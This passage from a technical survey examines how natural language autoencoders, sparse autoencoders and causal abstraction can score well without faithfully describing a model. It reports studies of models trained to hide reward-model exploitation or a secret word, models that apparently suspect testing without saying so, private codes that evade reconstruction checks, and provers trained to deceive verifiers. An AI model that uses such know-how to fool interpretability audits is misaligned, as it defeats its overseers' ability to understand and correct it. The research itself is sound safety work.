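The reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early layers, so it can approximately recompute the original activation if it reads the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) therefore lists repeating the context verbatim as a degenerate solution. Such an explanation contains no false statements, but an auditor learns nothing new from it because they already have the text.

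Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete copying by limiting the length of explanations and training on activations from longer texts, but partial copying can still produce a high FVE. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA whose verbalizer receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Its scores on their other evaluations held up, so the copying doesn't seem to have displaced much useful content. But an FVE in the range that researchers report for working NLAs is possible without any description of the model's processing.

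### Swapping the words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent change of vocabulary. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one recoding of texts. Apply it to everything the verbalizer $V$ writes, and have the reconstructor $R$ undo it before reading. The two steps cancel:

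$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

Every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, so any score that depends only on the round trip is unchanged.

In a toy example, the language has only two words, "dog" and "cat". The activation is $(1,0)$ for texts about dogs and $(0,1)$ for texts about cats, and the two are equally common. The verbalizer writes "dog" for the first and "cat" for the second. The reconstructor turns "dog" into $(0.96,0.28)$ and "cat" into $(0.28,0.96)$. The squared error in each case is $0.04^2+0.28^2=0.08$. Always guessing the average activation, $(0.5,0.5)$, would give an error of $0.5$, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1-0.08/0.5=0.84$.

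If the verbalizer and reconstructor both swap the words, the verbalizer writes "cat" for texts about dogs, and the reconstructor turns "cat" into $(0.96,0.28)$. The error is still 0.08 and the FVE is still 0.84, but a person who reads the explanations literally is wrong every time. A reader that hadn't learned the swap would expose it. For example, if the original reconstructor read the swapped words, its error would be 1.44 and its FVE would be −1.88.

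The true explanation and the false one score equally here, and the KL penalty can break the tie. Suppose that after the warm start the verbalizer wrote "cat" for the dog activation 1 per cent of the time. Always writing "cat" would then incur a penalty of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, before weighting. But the penalty favors whatever convention the warm start supplied, even a bad one.

In the experiment with implausible claims described earlier, the two NLAs differed only in their warm start and ended with almost the same FVE. Denamganaï reports that, during reinforcement learning, the share of claims a language-model judge rated plausible rose from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent for the NLA with the implausible start and fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent for the standard one. The reconstruction reward therefore did little to correct the implausible start, and it made the standard NLA's claims less plausible.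 The judge's ratings have not been validated, but the tenfold difference between the final ratings is unlikely to be all judging error.

Private codes can also arise when training starts normally. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on synthetic stories and market scenes made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the explanations developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. In one case the wording described a detail that the model hadn't yet processed. When Dingeto substituted an independently trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

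Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their much larger NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These tests would catch a code that depended on phrasing or order. They are weaker than changing the reader, because they could miss the swap of "dog" and "cat". The French translation of "cat" still means "cat", and a reconstructor built from a language model would probably treat the French word the same way as the English one.

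### What the explanations get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on questions with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA on one set of classification questions. They note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these questions, so the tests can compare NLAs but can't show that an NLA adds anything to reading the text.

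Their case studies are better evidence of that. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language well before the model replied in it, often before any plausible clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, then looked for such examples and found them. A private code or a vague summary probably wouldn't have led them to those examples.

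In another test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that a previous team had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to conceal this. Auditors with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic data didn't reliably help. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information from the documents describing the flaws. The verbalizer may therefore have drawn part of the answer from its own weights rather than from the activations it was given. The explanations would still be useful to an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence that an NLA describes particular activations.

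When Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. On 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations for more than 5 per cent of transcripts suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, and on seven of these 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. More realistic prompts generally made such explanations less common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the same pattern would appear if the activation recorded only that a prompt looks artificial, in which case the NLA has found something real but may be describing it wrongly.

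Other groups have also found hidden information with NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They used an NLA to describe the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

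### False details and longer training

The same explanations contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. One explanation of a passage on Korean history, for instance, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

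In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. They measured confabulation as the share of claims that the source text contradicts or fails to support, and combined this with a count of writing defects. The resulting index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations don't establish that better reconstruction produces false claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The measure may also count a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next as unsupported, because the source text doesn't include what comes next.

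Useful information increased over the same period. Lek and colleagues gave a judge explanations of near-identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. The advantage of the right explanation over the wrong one grew from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or false, but a judge who read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

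Dingeto's audit of a released NLA helps explain how both can be true. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop in reconstruction, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The explanations scored 0.84 overall, but only 2.1 per cent of the 1,517 claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Still, paraphrasing preserved the score while hiding the content words destroyed it, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject. The details may often be missing from the activation as well. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject.

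More training can make an NLA less useful for some purposes. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs on Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds for each of four training recipes. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the NLAs got better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but worse at revealing when a book was written and the method behind a maths answer that the model gave without working. The reconstruction reward kept improving, so someone using FVE alone to decide when to stop training would miss the decline. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, because space is limited, training replaces information that matters to an auditor with information that helps reconstruction more.

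### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï measured how well a reader can use an explanation to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, then up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A reader with some evidence about the conversation scored every account. The basic measure is the share of false versions that scored below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

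A lineup can give away its answer. If every rival contains an odd edit, for instance, the true account stands out even to a reader with no evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and called the result the shuffled-evidence floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

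The table gives results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. In two rows, the reader is a reconstructor, which turns the explanation and each account into activations and picks the account whose activation is closest to the explanation's. One reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and the other came from an NLA for Gemma, a different family of models. The last column gives the results when the true account is reworded.

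| Reader and evidence | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Co-trained reconstructor, explanation | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma reconstructor, explanation | 0.445 | 0.323 | 18.1% | 7.3% |

After rewording, the reconstructors' gains were no longer statistically significant, so the reconstructors had mostly been matching phrases. The language model's small gain from the explanation remained. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the language model scored 0.857, against about 0.5 for guessing. The explanations therefore identify which conversation an activation came from much more reliably than they convey what was true of it.

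For Qwen, the co-trained reconstructor had no advantage over the outsider, which is evidence against a private code as the cause. For Gemma's NLA, the co-trained reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's did on the original wording, so Gemma's explainer and reconstructor may share some conventions that an outsider cannot use. The language model still gained only about 25 per cent from Gemma's explanations.

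The near-perfect score from the conversation is partly a result of how the test was made, because another model had read each conversation and discarded rivals it couldn't reject. The test also doesn't show that the verbalizer lost the details. A linear classifier on Qwen's activations gained only 17.3 per cent, so many of the details may never have been in the activations in an easily readable form.

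A second experiment looked at information that was in the activation. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to see when the hint changed the answer. In comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. On a subset of questions where knowing the right answers did not help to tell the two cases apart, a linear classifier could separate them from Qwen's activations with an AUC of 0.84 (0.5 is chance), although the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.67 to 0.96. None of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations gained at most 8 per cent. Denamganaï tested explanations at only one position in each prompt, so explanations at other positions might have mentioned a hint.

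Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that, at least in other models, activations contain some of that information but the explanations omit it.

### Changing the reward

One possible remedy is to reward accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the source text and several possible continuations, and added its score to the reward. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. A standard NLA wrongly attributed a notice about Cornell's Korean programme to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural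 participation". The vaguer description is less likely to be false but also less informative, and in the extreme case an explanation could avoid false claims by being empty.

Limiting the supervision to the last 50 steps worked better. It substantially improved accuracy, and a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was lower sensitivity to injected concepts. But the scoring instructions neither rewarded nor penalized claims that the judge couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so this reward doesn't constrain the claims an auditor most needs.

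Dingeto tried rewarding explanations whose individual claims affected the reconstruction. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Lek and colleagues instead changed how reconstructions are scored. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. The best single guess still has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the explanation, so scoring a single guess gives the explanation no credit for ruling out half the possibilities. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the explanation for helping to remove the noise. In this example, the reward for the word "horizontal" is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

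Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and lowered the share of unsupported or false claims from 83.7 to 71.9 per cent for Qwen, from 77.8 to 60.8 for Gemma and from 81.3 to 72.8 for Apertus, a third open model. This improvement did not require an adversary, but most claims were still unsupported or false. The new reward also still doesn't penalize swapped words, because a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can undo the swap before removing the noise.

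### Rivals, provers and verifiers

Denamganaï used rival accounts only for testing, but they could also supply a reward. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for a text about dogs, a reader choosing between the accounts "dog" and "cat" would choose wrongly, and the verbalizer would lose the reward. The reader must not learn from the verbalizer's output, because it could then learn that "cat" supports the account "dog", much as a co-trained predictor learns the punctuation code. Training would also need reliable labels for which account is correct. For facts about a conversation, the labels can come from its text, and a second run without the hint can show whether the hint mattered, but there is no comparable check on what a model intends.

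Prover-verifier games add an opponent that tries to deceive the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. These roles resemble Merlin's and Morgana's, except that the provers write solutions instead of selecting features. Over training, the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also trains a model to deceive people more effectively.

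The helpful prover has to be both correct and easy to check, but training it to be easy to check can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the two jobs to separate models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other, a translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, although this was a qualitative judgement and studies with human readers have not yet been done.

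The translator's job is similar to the verbalizer's, since both put a fixed model's work into readable form. For maths problems, the verifier can learn from solutions labelled using known answers, but nobody has a list of true statements about an activation to train it on. Without one, a sneaky verbalizer and a verifier could converge on explanations that sound convincing, whether or not they are true.

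Dingeto's method, RECAP, creates such labels by training the model under study to keep chosen facts about the text easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic scenes, fresh NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where a fresh verbalizer's claims about the chosen facts were true 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with near zero without RECAP. The method also requires choosing the facts in advance and retraining the model, so it can't explain an existing model as it stands.

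Dingeto then had an adversary edit explanations so that they contained lies but still reconstructed well. The adversary removed about 87 per cent of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. A classifier reading the RECAP model's activations still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51, or close to guessing, on the ordinary model.

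## Sparse dictionaries that score well without describing the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People or language models then label the entries by looking at the inputs that activate them. The objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few entries, so a dictionary can score well even if some of its labels are wrong, or if its entries mostly reflect the input text rather than what the network has learned.

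### The loss and its variants

For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a long list of latents $z$, most of them zero. The decoder then adds up fixed directions $d_j$, each weighted by its latent:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' sizes:

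$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sparsity penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents.

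None of these losses refers to concepts. The argument for sparsity is that networks may represent far more features than they have dimensions, where each feature is a direction and only a few are present at once. If so, the true features give a sparse description of every activation, and a search for sparse descriptions might find those features. A list of 32 labelled latents is also easier to read than 768 raw numbers.

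But a sparse description doesn't have to consist of true features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could give every possible activation its own entry. This lookup table would reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### Shrunken, dense and dead latents

Training can reduce the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing each decoder direction's length at one or by including that length in the penalty.

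Even then, the penalty pulls latents towards zero. Suppose one latent is active and its correct value is $a$. Minimizing $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, so with $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$ the latent is 0.9. To measure this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and re-optimized their values. The values rose on average in SAEs trained with L1 but not in TopK ones. Re-optimizing closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so L1 has other disadvantages besides shrinkage.

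When $k$ is large, TopK SAEs can fail in a different way, by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and keeping them active on almost every input, as in principal component analysis. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, Gao and colleagues found many such dense latents at $k=512$ and some signs of them at $k=256$. The latents were noticeably less interpretable at $k=512$, but an automated test rated many of them easy to explain because a latent that nearly always fires is easy to predict.

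Dead latents never fire. A latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't easily revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. Dead latents resemble the unused latents of a collapsed VAE. They don't mislead anyone about the latents that still work, but they waste computation and worsen reconstruction. The objective doesn't cause the problem, since using the dead latents would lower the loss.

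Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, revived dead latents by resampling, which means periodically resetting the weights of latents that have not fired for many steps. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss instead. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The dead latents that come closest to firing, typically 512 of them, produce their own estimate $\hat e$ of this error, and the full loss becomes

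$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\|e-\hat e\|^2$$

The dead latents now receive a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This adds about 10 per cent to the compute needed for training. In an SAE with 16 million latents, this loss and an encoder that starts out aligned with the decoder together left only 7 per cent dead. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) also reports fewer dead latents with a loss of this kind, and *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends it to latents that are underused but not yet dead. The remedy remains in use, for example in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

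An SAE with few dead latents can still have this problem. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports an SAE with no dead latents in which more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired together. Anthropic researchers, in their Transformer Circuits Thread, attribute such clusters to the L1 penalty, which kills latents before they find a useful direction. Dead latents also occur in TopK-style SAEs. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, they persisted at low L0 despite the auxiliary loss, apparently because training had settled in a poor local minimum.

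### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a latent for a general feature often splits into latents for narrower ones, so that "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Both labels are accurate, so splitting isn't necessarily a problem, but it makes the division into features depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had found interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features".

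Absorption is more serious because it makes a label wrong. It arises when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Take 100 tokens, of which five are "short", 20 are other words starting with S, and 75 start with other letters. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as a direction $f_1$ and "short" as a direction $f_2$, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation is then $f_1+f_2$ for "short", $f_1$ for the other S words, and zero for the rest.

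A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both latents fire on "short". In an absorbing dictionary, the encoder vector for the S latent is $f_1-f_2$, so the two features cancel on "short" and the latent stays at zero. The decoder direction for the "short" latent is $f_1+f_2$, so this latent reconstructs both features by itself.

| Token | Number | Faithful: S latent | Faithful: "short" latent | Absorbing: S latent | Absorbing: "short" latent |
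|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other S words | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other words | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. The faithful one averages 0.30 active latents per token and the absorbing one averages 0.25, so the absorbing one scores better.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the L1 penalty from the two latents, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

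$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one. In the example this is $0.30-0.05\delta$, so gradient descent has a downhill path all the way to full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. If training holds it at length one, the "short" latent has to fire at $\sqrt2$, and the penalty at full absorption is about 0.27, still below 0.30. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the $k$ places on "short" for something else, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

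Here the degenerate explanation scores best. An adversary that searched for inputs with high reconstruction error wouldn't help, because the error is zero on every input. The penalty has to change, and Chanin and colleagues suggest methods that build a hierarchy into the dictionary, though they don't test them.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the S latent's alignment with "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part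 of its direction.

Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place. A latent that seems to detect deception could likewise fail to activate on some deceptive inputs, and looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly would not reveal those failures.

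### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE's scores show that it has found something the network learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five versions of each model:

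- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and its trained output matrix
- the model at its original starting point, before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, so that words had no consistent representation

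Heap and colleagues scored interpretability on 100 latents sampled from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then tried to identify from that description which passages had the activating tokens correctly marked. Its success was measured by AUC.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the control in explained variance and in the similarity between original and reconstructed activations. One common score, the share of the model's prediction loss that the reconstruction preserves, makes sense only for the trained version, because a random network predicts badly whatever activations it receives. The results were similar with ten times as much training data. In the smallest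 models, however, the random versions had lower interpretability scores.

Heap and colleagues then used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed lower in random models. Only trained models had latents that were active across many tokens and also easy to explain.

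Among the sampled latents from random networks, one fired on the token "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "Fest". Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that single-token latents like these explain much of the result, because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of hypothesis for a language model to predict. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a random-weights control in 2023. It also produced many single-token latents, and the rest had no interpretation that made much sense.

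### Does a random network preserve real structure?

These latents aren't fictions. The word "papers" really is in the text, and a random network's activations carry that information. Heap and colleagues give a simple reason. Suppose the input is $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\cdot\text{noise}$$

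If a network only mixes its inputs, the same sparse features remain in new directions, and an SAE could recover them.

Random networks may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from inputs with real sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks in language models mainly preserve sparse structure from the input or mainly add to it. If they mainly preserve it, an SAE on a random network faithfully describes a trivial computation. If they mainly add to it, some of the apparent features may be products of the architecture. High scores don't show in either case that the SAE has found something the network learned.

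### SAEs with frozen random parts

A second control keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions $d_j$ are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
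- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each latent are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active per token. Explained variance is the same measure as the FVE of an NLA. Sparse probing selects one or five latents to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps some of the latents for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its residents as French speakers. The causal editing score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

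| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
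| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

In the automated interpretability test, a language model described each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. In a single run, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an average score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

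Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't establish whether features are meaningful. The claim about metrics is well supported, but the claim about baselines is too strong because the headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the others. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder is close on one-latent probing but far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is level with the trained SAE on editing but well behind on five-latent probing.

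The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction orthogonal to that starting point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move each entry a long way towards a real feature within the constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any entry starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero. That rules out close alignment but not useful partial alignment. With a tighter limit of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691 and one-latent probing to 0.637, although editing still scored 0.681.

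### What the scores can show

Automated interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn when each latent should fire, so their high scores are not very surprising. The frozen encoder, which randomizes the firing patterns, scores much worse. The metric can therefore detect latents that fire incoherently, but it can't show whether a coherent latent reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found that a very small SAE with poor reconstruction had interpretability scores similar to those of their standard SAE.

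Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" scores well on an earlier version of the test, even though it is wrong about most uses of the word. Random passages that don't activate the latent rarely contain "stop", so they seldom expose the error. The absorbed S latent has the opposite problem, because its description is right whenever the latent fires but wrong on some inputs where it doesn't.

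Reconstruction scores depend heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE preserved 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance by the usual measure, which takes as its baseline the loss of a model whose activations are set to zero. But GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so the features were recoverable, but the others recovered almost none. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where TopK SAEs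 with frozen parts again came close to the fully trained version.

Explained variance can still help compare SAEs, however. When Korznikov and colleagues ran eight SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, ranking them by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by recovery of the true features. The best SAE explained 94.7 per cent of the variance and had an average cosine of 0.825 with the true features, while the worst explained 77.3 per cent and had a cosine of 0.309. Even so, someone who didn't know the true features would consider 77 per cent respectable.

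The causal editing test barely distinguishes between dictionaries at the other two sites that Korznikov and colleagues examined. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, one baseline had zero explained variance and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A method that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact perfectly. Similar scores at these sites are therefore weak evidence that random dictionaries work as well as trained ones.

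Trained SAEs beat the baselines on several measures. Across the three sites, their explained variance was significantly higher in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per condition, the remaining gaps may be real but too small to detect. On five-latent probing in a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE was wrong 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.1 per cent for the best baseline.

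Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because a word's meaning is already tied to a rare token, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the input.

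## Mappings flexible enough to find any algorithm in any network

Unlike SAE training, causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about how the network uses its activations. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be running, then looks for a map linking the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. If the hypothesis is right, changing an activation should change the output as the algorithm predicts. This is a more demanding test than reconstruction, but with a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm can pass it, even in a network with random weights.

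### Swapping one variable

In the hierarchical equality task, each input consists of two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm for the task has two internal variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and answers "true" if they are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this as their main example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

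Suppose the objects are numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, and a network modelled on theirs has four hidden units:

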